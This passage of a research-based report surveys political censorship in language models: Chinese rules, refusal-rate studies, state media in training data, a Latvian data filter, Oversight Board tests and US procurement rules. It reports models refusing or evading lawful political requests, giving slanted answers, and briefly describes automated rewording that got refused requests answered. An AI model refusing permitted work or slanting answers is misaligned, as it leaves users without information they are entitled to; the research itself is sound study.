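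Enforcement is less well documented than the rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation of the standard, says it is unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter demands on companies that compete fiercely and release models quickly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which says that specialised CAC teams audited models and concentrated on politically sensitive questions. According to the CAC's own account, which the paper also quotes, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources during a 2025 campaign, and other companies improved their blocking of political and pornographic content.

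### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu put 145 questions to nine models, four from Chinese developers and five from American ones. Each question asked for basic information about a person, event, law or organisation. The subjects came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model the whole set in 100 separate conversations, though they managed fewer with Baidu's Ernie Bot.

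When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. In a supplement, Pan and Xu report that BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, followed by questions about Uyghurs and Tibetans. It refused few questions about Chinese leaders or historical events. The other Chinese models followed a similar pattern.

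The method may count some admissions of ignorance as censorship. Pan and Xu classed a short reply as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". Their classifications agreed with those of human readers and a language model more than 90% of the time. A few admissions of ignorance could hardly explain a gap of 30 points or more.

Answer length is weaker evidence. BaiChuan's replies averaged 172 Chinese characters, the shortest of any model, but refusals are short. With refusals removed, the figures in the supplement average roughly 360 characters for the Chinese models and 510 for the American ones. Most of that difference comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000 characters per answer. Without GPT-4o, the American average falls to about 390. DeepSeek's answers were about as long as GPT-4's.

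Pan and Xu measured accuracy by counting answers that missed the key facts altogether. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek missed the key facts on about 22% of questions and Ernie Bot on nearly as many, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models tested. The rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5's.

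Some wrong answers disputed the question or left out the main point. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model said the government manages the internet lawfully and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Other answers were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. That error may not have been deliberate, since models make up facts about many obscure subjects and this one's training data may have contained little about Liu.

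### Regulation or training data?

The results are hard to interpret mainly because Chinese censors have removed sensitive material from the internet for decades. A model trained on Chinese text could therefore avoid or mangle political subjects even if no regulator ever examined it. Censored text can also influence models built abroad.

Pan and Xu tried to separate the explanations by asking the same questions in English. If Chinese-language training text were the whole cause, a Chinese model should behave much more like an American one when it answers in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

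They also looked at 30 less sensitive questions, such as those on the 1911 Revolution and the law against domestic violence. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the difference between the two groups shrank. If general technical weakness or excessive caution had caused the refusals, it would presumably have affected these answers too. The comparison is less useful for ruling out gaps in the training data, because censors removed mainly sensitive material, and those gaps would also affect mainly sensitive questions.

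The timing is also consistent with regulation having an effect. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may explain its openness.

They conclude that regulation may be an important cause but say their study can't prove it. The English comparison would be stronger evidence if the rules didn't affect English training data, but a developer that follows them screens foreign sources for the same political risks. Regulation can therefore affect answers partly through the training data, and testing answers alone can't show how much of a gap the developer created to comply and how much came from an already censored internet.

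### What users of the apps see

Pan and Xu sent their questions through an API, the connection programmers use to reach a model, so their results may not match what people see in an app. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders tested three chatbots, DeepSeek, Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. It set its accounts' location to New York and asked its questions in Chinese.

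None of the three gave any information about Liu Xiaobo's life. When the testers asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, it named several scientists, but the whole answer vanished as soon as the first characters of Liu's name appeared. Its answer also vanished when they asked it to compare the leadership styles of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin.

The censorship also shaped the answers the chatbots did give. All three praised China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", the Party's phrase, and called it superior to Western systems. Qwen dismissed reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation" and called the sites vocational training centres. When the group asked DeepSeek about a lead-poisoning scandal in July 2025 that had affected hundreds of children, it replied that the government had already taken steps to investigate,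 and it gave no more detail in response to follow-up questions. DeepSeek refused most often, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes more misleading.

*Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (Zhang, 2025), a smaller comparison, found a similar split between permitted and forbidden questions. DeepSeek, Ernie and ByteDance's Doubao explained how the Communist Party had improved living standards, but refused to say why Xi was consolidating power. This contrast is the better evidence of censorship, since a favourable answer alone does not indicate it. ChatGPT, for example, also credited the Party with reducing poverty. The contrast is what one would expect from models that must discuss the political system without harming its image.

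Reporters Without Borders published examples rather than rates and did not ask foreign chatbots the same questions. It is also an interested party, since one question was about its own press freedom index, which ranks China 178th of 180 countries. It found that answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Chinese, while Pan and Xu measured somewhat more refusals in Chinese. Both could be right, since an app may have filters that treat every language alike. DeepSeek and Baidu did not reply to the group's questions about their data and moderation, and Alibaba sent a general statement about developing its governance of technology.

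### The same petition in two countries

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Chinese models' high refusal rates reflect caution about politics everywhere. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. In one pair, the Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the petition was in China and directed the user to official channels.

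| Refusals, asked in English | Set in China | Foreign democracy | Fictional country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't explain a 62-point gap between otherwise identical requests. The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, which resembles the Oversight Board's finding that models more often refuse to criticize governments that punish criticism. Their gap was much smaller, but it means that a model can come to refuse more requests about China without being subject to Chinese rules.

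The researchers also varied whether a request only expressed an opinion or tried to organise other people. The Chinese models refused 33% of the opinion requests and 60% of the organising requests. They even refused 54% of requests to organise support for the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together. Article 17 of the Measures also singles out services with a capacity for social mobilisation. The models matched the censors' pattern only roughly, since they also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone.

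The refusals were not caused by the models confusing criticism with organising. When the researchers asked four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three that completed the task labelled 95% of the purely critical ones correctly. Developers may be blocking more than the state wants because a forbidden answer could harm them more than an unnecessary refusal, but the researchers could not test this against other explanations, such as training data or a side effect of ordinary safety training.

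In Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about a foreign country shrank to about 20 percentage points, partly because the models evaded more questions without openly refusing. Evasive replies made up 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore miss much of the censorship in the language most Chinese users speak.

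The broader comparison between countries was inconclusive. The difference between models' reluctance about politics and their reluctance about other harmful requests of similar severity was 18 points greater for the Chinese models than for the American ones. But randomly assigning the country labels to the eight models would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the gap disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini. The experiment is much better evidence that Chinese models treat China as a special case than that they are unusually strict about politics in general.

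### Hosted apps and downloaded weights

A filter in the app probably removed DeepSeek's list of laureates, because the model had begun to write Liu's name before the answer disappeared. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history. The national standard also requires companies to monitor what users type and to set rules for suspending those who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

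Companies can also update filters faster than they can change a model's weights, which takes further training. The standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, so an app can start blocking discussion of a new scandal within days. If a company offers a chatbot that runs on the phone itself as a public service in China, the standard still requires keyword checks on the device, regular updates and safety logs.

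An independently run copy of an open-weight model avoids these controls, but the censorship in its weights can carry over into products made abroad. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen. Liu, Yu and colleagues could not measure how much of the censorship was in the weights. They counted blocks by a hosting service as refusals, and their results for open-weight models combine those for a small Qwen model and a Meta model.

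Retraining can remove many of the refusals, as it did in the versions of DeepSeek-R1 described earlier, probably because the models still have much of the suppressed ability. Liu, Yu and colleagues used an automated search to reword English requests that the Chinese models had refused, and the models then complied with about three-quarters of them.

Retraining doesn't restore everything the developer kept out of the training data, and it may leave a slant on subjects the new examples don't cover. A lower refusal rate would not show whether retraining had corrected an answer that calls detention camps vocational training centres, because that answer isn't a refusal.

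It also doesn't help people who use DeepSeek's own app, and a company offering an uncensored copy to the public in mainland China would have to follow the same rules.

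## How state media and speech laws affect models built abroad

China's approval rules bind companies that offer chatbots in mainland China, but models built elsewhere are also less critical of some governments than others. American models tend to describe a country's rulers more favourably in the local language than in English if the state controls the press there. Many models are also less likely to write criticism of governments that punish it, even when the request comes in English from a free country. Researchers have found no evidence that any government asked for these results.

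### State-written text in training data

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026, reports six studies of the first effect. The researchers began by estimating how much text from the Chinese state a model's pretraining data might contain. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so the researchers used CulturaX, an open collection of web text with 189.5 million Chinese documents. They compared these documents with news articles scripted by China's Publicity Department and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. They counted a document as a match if its five-word sequences were similar enough to those in the state text.

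About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The rate was far higher for political subjects, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the paper's companion website. It reached 24% among documents that mentioned the Party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee). Not every match is propaganda, since a critical article that quotes a long official statement could match too.

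That 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, according to the same page. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because it counts state text on any site but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia itself. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. A developer that excluded official websites would therefore miss most of the state text.

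The researchers looked for traces of the text in commercial models, because its presence in an open collection doesn't prove that commercial developers trained on it. They gave each model the first half of 1,000 phrases typical of state media and 1,000 from ordinary Chinese web pages, then checked how closely its continuations resembled the real endings. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. The test was fairly lenient, as an ending could differ from the original by almost 40% of its length. The results are good evidence that the models were trained on such text, but a model that can complete a slogan doesn't necessarily give slanted answers.

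### What state text does to a model

To measure the effect of the text, the researchers continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2, in a version with 13 billion weights. They picked it because it had been trained on little or no Chinese state media, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, an article in Fortune. They trained separate copies on scripted news, on other news from state-controlled outlets, or on general Chinese web text from CulturaX. Then they asked about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics and compared each copy's answers with those of a version without extra pretraining. If the extra text had made no difference, each copy would have given the more favourable answer about half the time.

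After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model to nearly 80% of the questions asked in Chinese. The original called China an autocracy, but after retraining on 64,000 articles, the model denied this and described China as a democracy.

Part of that effect came simply from training on more Chinese text. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, another page on the companion site, shows that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, though scripted news did so most. The difference between scripted news and general web text is therefore a better measure of what the scripting added than the distance from 50%. The state may also be responsible for some of the general text's effect, because that text includes copied state articles and censors have removed much of the criticism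 people would otherwise have posted.

This is the only one of the six studies that shows state media causing a change in a model's answers. It is less certain how far the result applies to commercial models. Waight and colleagues urge caution because Llama 2 is small and old, and because models are more influenced by documents they were trained on recently. A commercial model is trained on state text mixed with other text and then goes through post-training, so the same articles might affect it much less.

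The change also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with mainland Chinese, such as Japanese, so asking a question in another language may reduce the slant without removing it.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models had learned from Chinese state media, they would probably describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. In one comparison, nine people read pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each came from. For questions about China, they rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other subjects, neither language had a clear advantage, so a more polite tone in Chinese doesn't explain the gap.

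The researchers then used language models as judges, which allowed them to compare many more answers. Osmonbekov reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In the main analysis, GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Opus judged Anthropic's, which isn't ideal, but human ratings and comparisons using real users' questions also found the Chinese answers more favourable. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT replied in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that the answer depends on how one defines democracy.

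In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says that language models "separate the message from the messenger". Someone who reads a claim in the People's Daily knows who publishes the paper, but the same claim in a chatbot's answer looks like the view of a well-informed outsider.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its language, which rules out widely shared languages such as English. The researchers asked the four models 6,051 questions. The less free a country's press was, according to Reporters Without Borders' index, the more the answers in its language favoured the people in power. In countries with a free press, the language made little difference.

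| Study | What the researchers compared | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open training data | Chinese web documents and state-written text | 1.64% match | State text is present, but its effect is unknown |
| Memorised phrases | Models' endings and the real ones | Models complete 3% to 10% of state phrases | Commercial models have probably read such text |
| Extra pretraining | Llama 2 with and without added state text | More favourable answers to nearly 80% of questions | Cause, in one small model |
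| Two audits of commercial models | Answers in Chinese and in English | Chinese answers more favourable in 69% to 88% of automated comparisons | The language changes the answer, for reasons that remain open |
| 37 countries | Language gap and press freedom | Less freedom, more favourable answers | Correlation only |

The results in the last two rows could have other explanations. A developer may have used different raters or guidelines for Chinese in post-training, or a model may adjust its answer to what it predicts a Chinese speaker wants to hear. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that training data, supported languages and moderation policies are hard to separate from outside. Countries without a free press also differ from the others in ways besides their media. For example, some of their languages have little text online, and a model that knows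 little might give a vague answer that a judge sees as favourable.

Waight and colleagues accept that no single study proves their case and rely on all six together. The combined results would be hard to explain unless state media played some part, because its text is in the training data, the models can recite it, and adding more of it changes answers in the expected direction. None of the six studies measures how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from state media.

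### Repeating the tests on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, so it covers models from 2023 and 2024 that their developers have largely retired. The researchers repeated their audits on models that were current when the paper came out. *Model Audit* describes the new comparison of answers in Chinese and English, which used nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Each model answered 828 questions about six countries, and a panel of six language models judged the answers. All nine were more favourable to China when they answered in Chinese.

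A test that only compares a model's Chinese answers with its English ones could make a thoroughly slanted model look balanced. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to China in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers also praised China. *Cross-Model Audit* explains that when the researchers compared models with each other within each language, V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both.

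The old and new figures aren't strictly comparable. In the original audits, refusals went to the judge like any other reply and usually lost. In the repetition, the researchers dropped every question that a model refused in either language, which removed 22.5% of the questions for V4 Pro and 23.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new results therefore cover only questions that a model answered in both languages, and may leave out the most sensitive ones.

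*Cross-National Audit* reports that the comparison across countries also held up, with about 135 questions per country. Newer models completed more of the state media phrases than the old ones, but some of that increase may come from changes to the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the new models, unlike the old ones, were told to continue the text without comment. Their replies could also be four times as long, and the revised scoring searched the whole reply for a match, so a longer reply had more chances to contain one.

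### State media in other languages

Chinese is far from being the language most exposed to state media. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. They took the articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of training data, so the dataset shows what a model could have read rather than everything the outlets published. They separated outlets whose government controls the editing, such as Russia's RT, from those with editorial independence, such as the BBC.

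Controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose from about 0.14% in 2013 to 0.18% in 2025. Their share of English state media pages rose much more, from 39% to 93%, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | about 0.14% | about 0.18% |
| Independent state media | about 0.22% | about 0.01% |

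The presence of controlled outlets grew only slightly, while independent ones almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change since 2024 to publishers that blocked web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for such datasets. An earlier shift, in 2016, came instead from controlled media, whose page count more than doubled.

The labels add some uncertainty because the researchers applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. The US government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America, moved from the independent to the controlled group in 2025, and the United States has more English pages in the dataset than any other country. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

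State media makes up a much larger share of the web in some smaller languages, including 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. Independent public broadcasters account for all of the 6.8% in Māori and the 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic, so a high share isn't always a sign of propaganda. But a model that learns Belarusian from the web has few other sources to balance what the state publishes.

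The figure for Chinese is only 0.2%, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The main reason is probably that Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere. Twelve per cent of 1.64% is about 0.2%, so the two results may be consistent, although they come from different collections and define state media differently. If this explanation is right, the figures for other languages may also leave out a lot of copied text.

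Li and colleagues also tested retrieval by asking four models, including GPT-4o, which country owned each of 251 disputed territories, in English and in the claimants' languages. When a question was in a claimant's language and the model could fetch only that country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest when the model read the country's English-language articles, which are aimed at foreigners. These articles may be more slanted, or models may adopt claims in English more readily. Letting the models fetch state media from all the claimants made their answers more consistent across languages.

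State media often lowered the models' accuracy, while Wikipedia usually raised it. But the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia, so Wikipedia was almost certain to do better.

Chatbots face a similar imbalance in the sources they can fetch when they search the web. FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that chatbots frequently send users to state media because it is free, while much of the prominent Western press is behind paywalls. Most large Western news sites also block AI companies' crawlers because the companies don't pay for access. The publishers have good commercial reasons to do this, but it leaves more room for governments that publish their version for free.

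### Filtering Russian text in Latvia

A developer can remove state media before training. The Latvian company Tilde did so for TildeOpen, an open-weight model for 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the company first excluded blacklisted websites, including Russian outlets under European Union sanctions. Bergmanis and colleagues treat this step as a legal obligation.

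The second step was the company's own choice. The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so the developers used a program to sort the text into 200 groups by topic. They removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. Bergmanis and colleagues believe that no one had filtered training data this way before, and they justify the filtering by the scale of Russia's propaganda on the web.

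The method removes text by subject, whatever the author says about it. It would presumably remove a Russian exile's report on the war along with the Kremlin's version, as well as Russian-language advice for gay teenagers and a Ukrainian's memories written in Russian. The model would then have to rely on text in other languages for these subjects, and that text has its own biases. It might also learn less about how Russians, including those who oppose their government, discuss them.

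Tilde applied the topic filter only to Russian, although Serbian is one of TildeOpen's main languages. In Li and colleagues' data, state media makes up about 1% of Russian web pages but 5% to 7% of Serbian ones, depending on the script, and nearly all of the Serbian state media comes from controlled outlets. Quantity isn't the only reason to filter, and a Latvian company has obvious reasons to worry more about Russia, but filtering only Russian shows that the choice of what to filter is partly political.

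It is unclear whether the filter made answers about the war more accurate or merely slanted them in another direction, because the paper's benchmarks cover only grammar, reading comprehension, general knowledge and translation. Researchers could test this by training two small models, one with the removed documents and one without, and asking both about the war in several languages. Tilde has at least published what it did, so others can object to it.

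Developers could also reduce repetition without judging anyone's opinions. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School in Barcelona whom Tang interviewed, suggests that they avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. Counting duplicates across different crawls only once reduces Li and colleagues' 118 million articles to 58 million. But removing duplicates would also reduce the number of BBC articles, and it can't restore criticism that censors kept from being published.

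### Asking for a protest flyer

State media may explain why a model praises a government, but not obviously why it would refuse to criticise one. In March 2026, the Oversight Board examined such refusals in ten models from five American developers and one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. It published the results in July.

The Board made seven requests. Two asked for criticism of an authority, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical poem. Three asked for a yes or no on whether the authority was doing a good job, whether there were good reasons to support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The other two concerned violence. Each request had versions about a public office, a named leader, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole.

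The Board chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It compared them with Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States, which lack such laws or hardly enforce them. It repeated every request five times and received 13,524 usable answers out of a possible 14,000.

The refusal rates given earlier, 14% for the freer places and 34% for the restrictive ones, cover the flyers and poems. The Board counted a reply as a refusal if it avoided the task, for instance with a "satirical" poem that contained no criticism. Its automated classification agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

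The average hides large differences between models. The Board gives both rates for eight of them.

| Refused flyers and poems | Freer places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

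The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, refused far more often, at roughly 45% for the freer places and 66% for the restrictive ones. The 14% and 34% figures therefore don't represent a typical model.

The Board sent its requests in English from an Australian internet address, through an API, with a system prompt that told the models to follow instructions exactly. The results show how the underlying models behave, but people who use a chatbot app or write in Thai or Turkish may see something different. Ten places are also a small sample, and the two groups differ in more than their speech laws. For example, mockery of American presidents and British royals is common in English, so a model has plenty to imitate.

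Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It has strong protections for free speech, so its speech laws can't explain why it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the countries that punish criticism. Anthropic's models refused requests about Taiwan most often. The models may have learned to treat anything to do with Taiwan and China as sensitive, or picked up the Chinese government's view of Taiwan from their training data.

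The Board is an interested party because Meta finances it through a trust and one of the ten models was Meta's. Meta's model did not perform especially well, and the Board says Meta had no role in the research. The Board also commissioned an outside review.

### Why models refuse

Models may learn the norms of restrictive countries from their training data. Thailand prosecutes people for insulting its king, and a model trained on many accounts of these prosecutions could learn to treat criticism of the king as forbidden. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to write flyers about the Thai and Cambodian kings, its reasoning nearly always mentioned laws against insulting them.

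Bias toward the governments in question is a less likely cause. When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to say that people should support the governments of the freer places. Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer about Xi Jinping, yet it advised against supporting the Chinese Communist Party on human rights grounds. A model that had absorbed state propaganda wholesale would be unlikely to do that. The DeepSeek models are an exception, because they always answered that there were no good reasons to protest against Chinese authorities.

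The models may instead be cautious about users' safety. They advised against protesting a restrictive government 232 times, and the word "risk" appeared in their reasoning in 57% of those cases, compared with 12% for the freer places. Nearly all the models that refused anything refused flyers more often than poems, which would make sense if they were trying to keep people from being arrested for handing out flyers. Requests sent this way normally don't show a model where the user is, so it may have allowed for a user in Bangkok even though the Board was in Australia.

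Caution doesn't explain the results for Taiwan, where a flyer against the president is legal. The models' own explanations are also poor evidence, as the Board warns.

The third possible explanation is that a developer deliberately trained its model to apply local laws, which all six developers tell their users to obey. But Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, which would be odd if Google had a company-wide policy. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also wrote every flyer the Board requested against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Turkey enforces its laws against insulting him, so a rule about obeying speech laws would have applied there too.

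The most plausible account combines the first two explanations. In this account, a model learns during pretraining to associate certain countries with danger and prohibition. Post-training that rewards caution would then turn the association into refusals, to an extent that varies by developer. The Board also suspects that training data produces the weaker patterns and post-training the more consistent ones. The combined account also fits the earlier results of Liu, Yu and colleagues, who used only lawful, nonviolent requests so that violence could not explain the refusals.

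The Board did not vary the user's location, but doing so could test the role of caution. Researchers could request the same flyer about the Thai king, saying in some requests that the user lives in Brisbane and in others that the user lives in Bangkok. Refusals should be much less common for Brisbane if their purpose is to protect the user, but location should make little difference if the models have learned a general rule against criticising the king.

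Developers could settle whether this is deliberate policy by publishing their post-training guidelines. The Board also wants them to tell users when a law or a government request has affected an answer. Meta declined to comment to Osmonbekov, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

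## United States pressure over political bias in chatbots

Developers in the United States don't need government approval to release a chatbot, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech largely prevents officials from ordering a private company to express or avoid a political view. Officials who consider chatbots biased have therefore tried less direct methods. The federal government has set conditions for the models it buys, Missouri's attorney general has demanded records from four companies, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed treating hidden political tuning as deception.

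### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which limits which language models federal agencies may buy. In the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (The White House, 2025), the administration blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) for distorting models' answers and gives three examples without naming the companies. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

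The first example matches Google's Gemini and is the best evidence for the administration's complaint. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and admitted that its tuning for diversity had gone wrong. Google had adjusted the model for a social purpose without telling users, and the model had produced historically false pictures. Users noticed within weeks because the pictures were absurd, but a slight slant in a written answer would be much harder to spot.

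The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this last condition by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so the order allows a political slant if the vendor discloses it.

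The principles are hard to apply because the order treats some disputed subjects of research as ideology. Its list of DEI concepts includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, and it names no conservative equivalents. If an official asks a model whether employers discriminate against black applicants, a fair summary of the large body of research on that question would seem to satisfy the first principle. A reader who regards systemic racism as dogma might still think it breached the second.

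The order applies only to federal purchases and states that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models in the private market. It could still affect public chatbots, because training a model is expensive and a developer might prefer to change the one it sells to everybody rather than train a separate one for the government. The developer could also give the government a separate system prompt or a retrained copy, which would leave the public chatbot unchanged.

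### What vendors must disclose

The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to write instructions for agencies. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, as memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo repeats both principles but omits "such as DEI" from the second. It covers every language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where it only encourages compliance. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

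Vought set a minimum level of disclosure for every purchase and a longer list that agencies can choose from, depending on how they plan to use the model.

| Subject | Every purchase | If the agency wants more |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Acceptable use policy and user guides | Tools for adding instructions, comparing answers and showing sources |
| Training | A summary document covering the model, system or data | Steps that affect factual accuracy, and any training done abroad |
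| Instructions and filters | No separate requirement | System prompts, types of output blocked, and changes made by a reseller |
| Bias | A way for users to report answers that violate the principles | Results and methods of the vendor's bias tests |
| Other governments | No separate requirement | Changes made to comply with any other government's regulations |

Large developers already publish most of the documents in the middle column, so the minimum is easy to meet and reveals little about hidden tuning. The longer list is more useful because it includes system prompts and bias tests, but the memo does not require anyone to publish what vendors give the agency. It also advises agencies to avoid demanding weights and other sensitive technical data.

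Under the last row of the table, an agency can ask whether a vendor changed its model to comply with rules from China, the European Union or a US state. The list has no matching question about changes made to satisfy the US federal government.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, turns the memo into a contract clause. The order prohibits developers from intentionally building in ideological judgements. The clause goes further by requiring the department's contractors to ensure that a model's default answers don't promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. A contractor could therefore breach the clause through a slant its model picked up from the web.

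Contractors must test for political and demographic bias, including with "prompt pairs", which are matching questions about opposing sides. They must correct, at their own expense, any material bias the government identifies, recheck the model every year, and give notice before changes to training data, safety policies or moderation that could affect its neutrality. The department can ask for information about system prompts. All these duties also apply to subcontractors. The letter exempts common products in which AI is a minor element, such as Microsoft Word, and does not yet cover the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

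Read literally, the neutrality requirement conflicts with the requirement to be truthful. An answer that vaccines don't cause autism puts the opposing view at a disadvantage, but treating both views as equally plausible would be inaccurate. The clause gives neither duty priority, so much depends on the officials who enforce it.

If a contractor breaks the clause, it first gets a written notice and a deadline to fix the problem. If it misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the evaluations that agencies consult before awarding future contracts, or end the contract. Under the executive order, a vendor that loses a contract this way also pays to decommission the model. Vought told agencies to describe the requirements as "material" to payment, which could also expose a dishonest vendor to liability under the False Claims Act.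 That law allows the government to recover triple damages from contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment, and whether the falsehood was material is part of the legal test.

### What the government may demand as a buyer

The First Amendment gives the government far more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. An agency that wants a neutral research assistant can refuse to pay for a partisan one, just as it can choose the wording of its own leaflets. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation strongly oppose the FTC's plan, but their joint comment to the agency, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), concedes that the executive order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys for itself.

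But the government can't use its money to control what a supplier says elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but this rule dictated the groups' own beliefs. Contractors also have some protection against retaliation. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court ruled that a local government could not end a contractor's work simply because he had criticised it.

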